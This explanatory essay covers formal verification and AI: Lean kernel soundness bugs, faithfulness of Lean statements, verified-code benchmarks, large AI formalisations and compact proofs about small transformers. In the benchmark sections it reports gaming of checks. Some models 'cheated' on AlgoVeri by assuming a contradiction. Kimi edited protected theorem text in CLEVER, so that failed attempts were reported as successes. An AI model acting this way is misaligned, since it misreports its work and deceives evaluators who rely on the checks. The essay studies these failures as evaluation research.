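Tests can also compare the formal model with the program. In *differential fuzzing*, a tool runs both on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. This is hard for a group of servers, where the result depends on the order in which messages arrive. *Trace validation* instead records what the real system does and checks whether the formal model allows that sequence of events. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies these ideas to the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp. Both methods can reveal mismatches but can't prove that there are none.

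Proofs about machine code need no such translation, but they still depend on a model of the machine. The RISC-V proofs, for example, use a single-threaded model.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the disproof, which had no missing steps.

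The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Another part of Lean normally catches such faulty definitions before they reach the kernel, so people were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident.

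Independent kernels are meant to protect against this kind of bug, but the disproof also passed nanoda, the main alternative kernel. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had left out, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had since fixed. The disproof needed both bugs to pass both kernels. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

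Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck. Paulson, who develops the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Counterevidence came within days, when a security-focused AI system from OpenAI helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

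A second kernel helps more when it differs more from the first. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Users also need current versions, since old ones may have bugs that are now public.

The longer-term repair came in October, when de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and also proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, in which `False` can't be true. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. It also doesn't slow con-leche down, which checks the whole of Lean's main mathematical library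 in about 100 seconds.

Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so con-leche's guarantee still depends partly on the official kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now go undetected only if kernels that rely on different compilers all accepted it. De Moura warns that the present way of passing proofs to other kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some Lean users propose.

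### Four questions about a Lean proof

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot establish that its theorem is the one people wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
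4. Does a second kernel agree?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can then succeed.

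The proved statement can also cover less than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume that it did, though OpenAI never claimed this.

Reading a statement can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is Axiom's proof of the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false. Proving a weak theorem doesn't provide the same evidence.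 For example, a theorem that a program doesn't crash can remain provable when a definition is wrong.

Compiling the code is routine for small projects. But Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the list of axioms had changed for eight theorems, though their meaning had not. The most serious problem was that thirteen statements in the site's prose claimed more than the files proved.

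### What a translation into Lean can lose

Mathematicians often want to know whether a prose proof is correct, and a valid Lean proof of the same theorem doesn't settle this. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the prose proof was wrong.

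They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. A lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5. This weaker lemma was enough for the Lean proof, so the theorem stands, but Lean didn't check the stronger lemma in the paper.

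Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation that contains a number n and several other unknowns. It defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. Otherwise, the passage is meaningless and a faithful translator has to refuse it.

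The equation x + y − n = 0 is one such case, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. A simple Lean translation still passes because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In the translation, N is therefore 0, r is 1, and the identity holds.

To avoid this mistake in general, a translator would have to decide whether N exists for any equation it might be given. This is harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. A machine that could solve the halting problem could find out whether the equation has a solution for any single n, by checking whether a program that tries every combination of numbers ever stops. But to establish that N doesn't exist, it would have to do this for infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues show that even this machine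 would fail on some equations, and that there are passages harder still, with no limit to how hard they can get.

The result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't show that ordinary definitions are hard to translate. It also doesn't affect whether checked theorems are true. For software, a proof about a program seldom has a prose version that it needs to match, but the specification still needs to match the user's request.

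Models also seem to struggle with this in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as done. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error.

### An objection from 1979

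The argument that formal proof can't replace human understanding is much older than language models. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after other people have read the proof, explained it to one another, used the result and failed to find a mistake. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that only a "tiny fraction" of published theorems ever win the understanding and trust of many mathematicians.

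Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected that hardly anyone would read them and that trust in them would never build up. They therefore thought program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose". In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agreed that proof is a social activity, but argued that formal verification could support that activity without replacing it.

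In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) returns to the objection now that many engineers have become enthusiastic about verification. Like Kleppmann, Gavran thinks AI has made verification both easier and more necessary. Gavran adds the commercial argument that once writing programs is very fast, the remaining gains lie in making sure they are correct.

The 1979 objection now looks mostly wrong about proofs, because a kernel can check millions of lines that no person will ever read, and the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding them. The objection looks mostly right about specifications, because people still gain confidence in a definition as De Millo and colleagues described, by reading it, using it and arguing about it. That takes time, and AI produces new definitions much faster than people can examine them.

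Keles (2026) makes a similar point about reputation in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. When people heard that CompCert or seL4 was formally verified, they assumed that the theorems were worth proving. Other researchers had reviewed both projects and built on them, yet both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far too much to scrutinize that closely. Keles would drop the phrase and have developers state which properties of a program they have proved and what they had to trust.

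### Testing alongside proof

Keles also argues that people should keep testing verified software. A failed test leads to a bug report, which another person can read and reproduce. A theorem is a claim about every input, and a mistake in any definition, formal model or checker can undermine it. Keles therefore trusts a bug report more than an announcement of a verified system.

This comparison is a little unfair to proofs, because it sets a bug someone found against a claim that there are none. A test suite that finds no bugs is much weaker evidence than a theorem about the same property. But tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can expose mistakes in the assumptions behind a proof. In the Axon project, for example, testing revealed the clash with macOS over a register.

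Tests have a similar weakness to specifications, because someone has to define what counts as a failure. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes and memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same discount code twice. This wouldn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would be unlikely to detect the bug, and a theorem that the shop's software never crashes would still be true.

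Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs. They tested the methods on past logic bugs and also searched for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. After finding a bug this way, developers can also improve a later proof by adding to the specification the rule that the program broke.

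## Theorem proving as a test of reasoning

A checked proof gives information about a program and may also give some about the model that wrote the proof. Many tests of reasoning ask for a short final answer, which a model can guess, remember or reach by a faulty argument, whereas a proof has to contain the argument. Researchers therefore use theorem proving to measure how well models reason, and several groups have built benchmarks from program verification.

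### Why a proof might be a good test

A proof checker such as Lean can grade a proof without human judgement, and everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong. Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean display a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, so anyone who reruns an old benchmark should use a newer version of Lean.

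Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but it earns no credit in theorem proving, because a model that correctly guesses that a theorem is true still has to prove it. Luck can help the model find a proof, since some evaluations allow 128 attempts at each theorem, but a proof found this way is still valid.

A proof fails if any step is wrong, so a model must be very reliable to complete a long one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 100-step proof with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. Real systems do much better because they read the checker's error messages and repair the proof. Their scores therefore reflect both how often they make mistakes and how well they correct them.

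Finally, there is no limit to how hard theorems can get. Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, because no computable formula can give, for every provable statement, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given a program, we would compute the bound for the statement "this program stops" and check every possible proof up to that length. A program that stops always has a proof that it does, namely a record of its run, so if we found no proof, we would know that the program runs forever.

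### What program proofs demand

Proofs about programs often need little mathematical insight but a lot of bookkeeping. One of the Rust programs that Ganguly and colleagues translated into Lean sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem is only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list as long as its input, not that the numbers are in the right order.

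The program first splits the input into two lists, one for numbers from even positions and one for the rest. After i positions, the first list has ⌊(i + 1)/2⌋ elements and the second has ⌊i/2⌋, so after five positions they have 3 and 2. The proof needs these exact counts because the last loop reads from the two lists in turn, and would run past the end of a list that was too short. The proof must also show that no swap changes a list's length. The program has 67 lines, and the file with the finished proof has 336.

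Another theorem concerns a program that counts distinct values along the diagonals of a grid. Adding the same number to every cell should not change the result, because it doesn't change which cells are equal. That is the whole mathematical argument, but the Lean proof has to follow two runs of the program through six loops. Its file is 1,167 lines long, the longest that Ganguly and colleagues' system, EasyProver, completed for these programs.

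EasyProver could not prove within 30 minutes that a 66-line merge sort finishes without an error on lists of up to 50,000 numbers. The program has eight loops whose positions depend on one another. It also calculates some positions before checking whether they are past the end of the list, so the proof must show that these positions also fit in a machine integer.

Some algorithms also require reasoning about a whole data structure at once. A red-black tree, for example, stores sorted data and colours each node red or black to keep the tree balanced. Every path from the top to the bottom must pass through the same number of black nodes. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement of neighbouring nodes keeps them in order, but a model has to account for every path to prove that a complete insertion is correct.

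Mathematical proofs can draw more on libraries of known results than program proofs can. Li and colleagues point out that the two also use different tactics. Mathematical proofs use tactics such as automatic reasoning about inequalities, while program proofs more often need induction on lists or facts about machine integers. Skill at one kind of proof may not carry over fully to the other. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, but only about half of its sample of statements about Rust programs. This comparison is rough because the model may have seen solutions to the competition problems in training, and some of the unresolved statements may be false.

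### How the benchmarks work

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early benchmark, DafnyBench, as a test of filling in missing hints. A model receives an existing Dafny program and has to supply the invariants and assertions that the verifier needs. The task tests nothing if the verifier can check the program without these hints, as it usually could in the experiment on Dafny's blog.

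Later benchmarks ask for more. In VeriBench, a model starts from a Python program and has to produce a Lean version and a specification. CLEVER starts from a description in English. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, explain its 161 problems, which CLEVER's creators adapted from the short Python exercises in HumanEval. Each has four stages:

1. The model writes a specification without seeing the benchmark's own, called the reference.
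2. It proves that the two specifications are equivalent.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference specification.

In the original evaluation, no system completed all four stages for more than one of the 161 problems.

AlgoVeri tests whether a model can write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. It covers 77 textbook algorithms, each with matching specifications that experts wrote by hand in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For some of the hardest tasks, the experts also proved that each clause of the specification can be satisfied and that removing it would allow unwanted behaviour. For example, a sorting program could return any sorted list if the specification didn't require it to return the same elements it received. The model may use the verifier's error messages to revise its work. If the verifier accepts the result, a language model then judges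 whether the program uses the requested algorithm.

Several newer results cover only the proof stage. The table includes VERINA, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks with complete Lean programs and specifications.

| Benchmark | Best baseline tested by Li and colleagues | Goedel-Code-Prover | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 24.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 25.5% | 54.0% | 79.0% |
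| AlgoVeri | 23.4% | 62.3% | 100% |

The EasyProver column counts a theorem as resolved if the system proves or refutes it, while the other columns count only proofs. EasyProver's CLEVER score covers the 143 tasks that work with a newer version of Lean.

### The same algorithms in three languages

AlgoVeri can help test how much of a score reflects reasoning. If scores depended only on how well a model reasons about algorithms, a model should score about the same in each language. In the table below, the first figure is the share of solutions the verifier accepted, and the second is the share that also passed the judge.

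| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash fully solved 31 of the tasks in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. Zhao and colleagues looked at its errors over 15 rounds of revision. In Dafny, it soon fixed its syntax errors and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors, probably because it had to follow two sets of rules at once and had seen little Verus code in training. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist and had trouble applying real ones.

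Unfamiliar notation therefore explains part of the gap, but the three languages also require different amounts of work. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof must spell out. Such solvers can do a lot without a language model, and Galois mentions one that runs a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's cloud storage, with nobody writing a proof. Verus programs use fixed-width numbers, so a proof must rule out overflow, whereas Dafny's whole numbers have no size limit. The Dafny score thus partly reflects the solver's reasoning, while inexperience with the language lowers the model's Verus and Lean scores.

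Even the ranking of the two models depends on the language. The verifier accepted more of Gemini's solutions in Dafny and more of Codex's in Lean, although Codex had only eight rounds.

The judge rejected 12 of Gemini's 43 accepted Dafny solutions. Some models had cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others had verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which fails to follow instructions but can still involve sound reasoning. Using a judge also brings back some of the fallible judgement that a proof checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

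Goedel-Code-Prover's 62.3% in Lean isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 7.8%. Gemini had to write both the program and the proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover had only to write proofs about programs that GPT-5.2 had written and Li and colleagues had checked by hand. It also used a long search with up to 32 parallel runs. The baselines in the first table are a fairer comparison because they too had only to write proofs, though Li and colleagues warn that the amounts of computation differed. Random testing also found counterexamples to 14 of the 77 theorems, so no prover could have proved those 14.

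The result shows that a small model with a good search method could find many of these Lean proofs. The same search raised the VERINA score of GPT-OSS-120B, an existing open model, from 20.1% to 44.9% without changing its weights. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget.

How models respond to feedback is better evidence about their reasoning. Gemini kept making good use of error messages after the first few rounds, and its pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled over all 15. GPT-OSS-120B also received error messages but stopped improving after about three rounds. For the same amount of computation, it did about as well by starting afresh each time as by revising its earlier attempts.

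### An audit of CLEVER

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing because its specifications contain mistakes. Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents on all of CLEVER's problems, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the Lean code expressed the condition incorrectly. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, a specification for `Largest` that allows for empty lists might require that *if* the list is non-empty, then the result is in the list. With the mistake, it would require that the list is non-empty *and* the result is in the list. No program can satisfy this, because it is false for an empty list whatever the program returns. Among the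 other faults, the most common was misreading the English description.

Four problems were impossible for other reasons. One of them would have required a proof of the Collatz conjecture.

Requiring a match to a single reference also caused problems when the reference was sound. In 13 problems, the English description allowed a second reasonable reading, often because it didn't say how to handle unusual inputs. A model that chose that reading got no credit. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write several specifications for each of the 105 problems where its previous attempt had not matched the reference. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications matched a reference.

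Across all its runs, Claude wrote specifications it judged valid for 159 problems, but proved a match for only 67. For problems without impossible components, it wrote a valid specification, a program and a proof in 151 of 157 cases. Under CLEVER's rules, the best total was 59 of 161. The original result was one, though those tests used older models and a ten-minute limit.

The 151 successes are less certain than the 80 faults. CLEVER's creators checked the faults, but the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work. The three models largely agreed on the faults. The researchers used Claude's runs to classify 81 problems as faulty, including one with a bad helper function, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them flagged 77 of these.

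Faulty specifications can raise scores as well as lower them. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 faulty problems. These are valid proofs of the wrong property. Even the equivalence test can pass for a bad reason. For specifications P and Q, it asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(f satisfies P on all inputs) if and only if (f satisfies Q on all inputs)

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f, so the equivalence is true. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time, or also requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

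In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes, until the researchers added a program that restored the original text.

These faults affect the proof-stage scores differently. A false or badly chosen theorem can still be a fair test of whether a system can prove or refute a fixed statement, but success on it isn't evidence that the system can produce software that matches the English description.

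### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The largest formal proofs provide a different kind of evidence because each is a single very long task. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A comparator confirmed that the final statement matches the library's version.

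The agents followed a published proof, a simplified version of the one that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, so they already had the main ideas. They still had to supply every step that a mathematician would leave to the reader and build much of the theory that the proof relies on. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about what to do next.

The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. As with AlgoVeri, the result depended on the tools as well as the model.

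Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is strong evidence that models can keep a very long argument consistent, since one false lemma would have broken everything built on it, but weaker evidence that they can discover arguments. Anthropic cites AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, as evidence of discovery.

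The classification of finite simple groups is closer to program verification than Fermat's Last Theorem is. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one participant proposed the classification as a standard challenge for AI because its arguments are long but need much less advanced machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem. The participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to do it.

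Axiom Math finished formalising the proof in October 2026, according to its announcement, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The proof fills about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to formalise it. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. An agent that only copied the text into Lean would have got stuck at each error, so the project also required some reasoning.

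### Saturated benchmarks and remembered proofs

Theorems can get harder without limit, but a benchmark contains a fixed set of them. Once a system has resolved them all, the benchmark can no longer show whether the next system is better. In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues described writing verified code as far from solved. By October, EasyProver had resolved every AlgoVeri theorem in Lean.

The usual response is to write harder tasks. The Lean website has a public leaderboard of difficult formalisation problems, which Axiom Math's system leads with 264 solved. Ganguly and colleagues automatically generate theorems about translated Rust programs, so they can produce more as models improve. Sosso and colleagues recommend moving from single functions to whole code repositories, but only after fixing the faults in existing benchmarks.

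Training data is a harder problem, because a model may have seen the test problems before. AlgoVeri uses textbook algorithms, and CLEVER's exercises have been public in another form since 2021. A proof recalled from training is poor evidence of reasoning, even if it is valid. Li and colleagues searched for overlap between their training problems and the 427 test problems, and found two suspicious pairs, neither of which would have revealed a proof. Their search can't cover what the underlying model learned before they began to train it.

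New theorems reduce the risk of memorization. The programming problems that Ganguly and colleagues used were public, but the Lean translations and the statements about them were new. Sosso and colleagues withheld the agents' solutions to CLEVER and published digital fingerprints of them instead, to keep future models from learning the answers. Memory also helps less with very long proofs. Claude could draw on the outline of Wiles's argument, but nobody had written most of the 13 million lines before.

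### Work that a checker cannot grade

Much reasoning, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible or a historical explanation is convincing, has no formal statement for a checker to verify. Checkers also make it easy to reward models during training, so models may get far more practice at provable tasks than at others. A high score could then overstate how well a model reasons in general, and none of these benchmarks tests whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

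A large proof does test some open-ended decisions, such as which definitions to use and which lemmas to attempt first. A checker doesn't grade these decisions directly, but bad ones make the proof much harder to finish. The checker is less helpful for testing interpretation. In CLEVER, grading failed when models had to turn ambiguous English into a precise statement, and AlgoVeri needed a second model to decide whether a program used the right algorithm.

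A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof. EasyProver can try many tactics at once and keep only the one that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the attempts was about 30,000. The finished file would have been the same if the model had instead remembered the tactic or worked it out.

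In a separate document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic published excerpts of the reasoning Claude wrote as it worked on the theorem. Lean checked the proof, but not whether this text accurately describes the calculations inside the network that produced it.

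## Proving what a small network does by understanding it

A proof about a network's own behaviour has to start from its weights. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proved theorems about small transformers that output the largest number in a list, the same task as the program `Largest`. They wanted *compact proofs*, which take much less computation to check than running the network on every input. Writing one requires some understanding of how the network works, so they also proposed using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks.

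The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work. It hopes that people can one day understand a network deeply enough to verify that it won't behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. Gross and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove things about it.

### The network and the theorem

Each network has a single layer containing only one attention step. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63, each as one token, and gives a score to each of the 64 possible answers. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. Each saw 384,000 random lists in training, less than 2.5% of the possible lists.

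The theorem for a given network is that its accuracy, the share of all lists it gets right, is at least some number b. The proof has two parts. One is a procedure C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for *any* weights W,

C(W) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights W

People have to prove this inequality only once. Running C on a particular network then gives b, and the record of that run completes the proof. The result holds even if the researchers misunderstood the network when they designed C, though b may then be too low to be useful.

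Such proofs vary in how much computation they take and how tight their bounds are. The computation is measured as the number of arithmetic operations that C performs, since the general argument is short by comparison. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every list gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while a procedure that always returns 0 takes none and gives only a trivial bound.

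These proofs fall short of the standard of machine-checked proofs in Lean or Rocq. Gross and colleagues wrote the general arguments as ordinary mathematics, and only sketched some of those for the procedures that need less computation. The arguments also assume exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. The researchers expect existing methods could bound the rounding error, but left this to future work.

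### The cost of trying every list

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list, which means 64⁴ lists of four numbers or 64²⁰ (about 1.33 × 10³⁶) lists of twenty. The researchers estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations for four numbers and 2¹⁴⁸ for twenty. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to complete the twenty-number proof.

### What the attention step does

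Because the network has only one layer, the researchers could describe it completely with five tables. One gives the attention score for every pairing of the last number with a number in the list. Another shows how attending to a number changes the score of each answer. A third shows how the last number affects these scores without going through attention. The other two are small and cover the effects of position.

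Gross and colleagues examined these tables in one network, then used statistics to confirm the pattern in all 151 networks. The attention score hardly depends on the last number, and rises by about 1.24 on average when the number attended to rises by one. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a number gets about e¹·²⁴ ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as a number smaller by one.

In the list 12, 40, 38, 7, for example, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, or about 92% of the attention compared with 8%, with almost none left for 12 and 7. Attending to a number adds about 22 points more to its own score than to the average other answer. With these averages, 40 beats 38 by about (0.92 − 0.08) × 22 ≈ 18 points. The direct effect of the last number is only about 2.5 points, too small to change the result.

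The network therefore finds the largest number by attending to it and copying it. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only one list in 7,000. A number's position in the list matters very little. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Grouping the lists

The tables let a proof cover many lists with one check. Take the list 12, 40, 38, 7 again, and pick any wrong answer. Let sₓ be the number of points by which attending to x favours the wrong answer over the right one, including the fixed direct effect of the last number. Let eₓ be the exponential of x's attention score. Ignoring position, the wrong answer's total lead is the weighted average

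(s₇e₇ + s₁₂e₁₂ + s₃₈e₃₈ + s₄₀e₄₀) / (e₇ + e₁₂ + e₃₈ + e₄₀)

and the right answer wins if this is negative. Now write P for s₇e₇ + s₄₀e₄₀ and Q for e₇ + e₄₀, and split each in half:

((P/2 + s₁₂e₁₂) + (P/2 + s₃₈e₃₈)) / ((Q/2 + e₁₂) + (Q/2 + e₃₈))

This adds the numerators and the denominators of two fractions. If both denominators are positive, the result lies between the two fractions, as 4/6 lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The fraction (P/2 + s₁₂e₁₂) / (Q/2 + e₁₂) is the lead for the list 12, 40, 12, 7, and the other is the lead for 38, 40, 38, 7. If the network is right on both of those lists, both leads are negative for every wrong answer, so the lead for 12, 40, 38, 7 is also negative and the network is right on that list too.

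Gross and colleagues call a list *pure* if it contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other. Their procedure tests only pure lists and assumes the worst possible order for each. This loses little accuracy because position matters so little.

Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 7, and 40 appears only once. The procedure tests each of the 40 numbers from 0 to 39 as the repeated number. If 38 of them pass, the network is right on every list whose two remaining numbers are among those 38. The 40 can be in any of 3 places, so this covers 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists. The procedure counts the other 468 lists of this type as failures, although the network may be right on some of them.

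For lists of four numbers, this takes 178,816 checks, about one for every ninety lists. For lists of twenty numbers, it takes 1,576,576 checks to cover 1.33 × 10³⁶ lists. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations of a largest, a last and a third number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% for four numbers. The researchers also trained 604 networks on other versions of the task and applied the same procedure. It guaranteed 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes each. Nobody can calculate the true accuracy for twenty numbers by brute force, but sampling gives an estimate of about 99.5%.

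The procedure also shows which groups of lists the network certainly gets right. The researchers can therefore reweight the groups to get a bound for lists that aren't uniformly random, though the bound may be poor if the new distribution gives more weight to lists that the procedure couldn't verify.

### Cheaper proofs

A proof that takes less computation than the cubic one can't involve checking every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues used several shortcuts, each based on something they had learned about the network.

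One shortcut treats small numbers together. The network pays little attention to numbers far below the largest, so the procedure chooses a minimum gap from the largest number and assumes that every number beyond that gap does as much harm as the worst of them. It counts a list as a failure if any number other than the largest falls within the gap.

Another shortcut is to bound two parts of the calculation separately, but this can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose one part is 10 when y = 1 and −10 when y = 2, while the other is −10 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20, because the minimums occur at different values of y. If the first part depends almost entirely on y, the researchers can move its average for each y into the second part and bound only the small remainder separately. In this example, that gives a bound of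 exactly 0. They call this the "mean+diff trick", and it raised the accuracy that one proof could guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The third shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores. *Singular value decomposition* breaks a table into simpler pieces that add up to the original. Each entry in a piece is a number for its row times a number for its column. In the attention table, the largest piece was about 600 times the size of the next. The procedure can calculate with this piece alone and bound the error from leaving out the rest. The same method works, though less well, for the table of direct effects.

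Combining variants of these shortcuts gave 100 strategies, or 102 with the brute-force and cubic proofs. The table below shows results for the main families on lists of four numbers, averaged over the 151 networks. In the second column, v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the length of the list (4) and d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32). The last column, *unexplained dimensions*, counts the values that a proof must read from the network because the explanation doesn't predict them.

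| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct effect | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Both simplified | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
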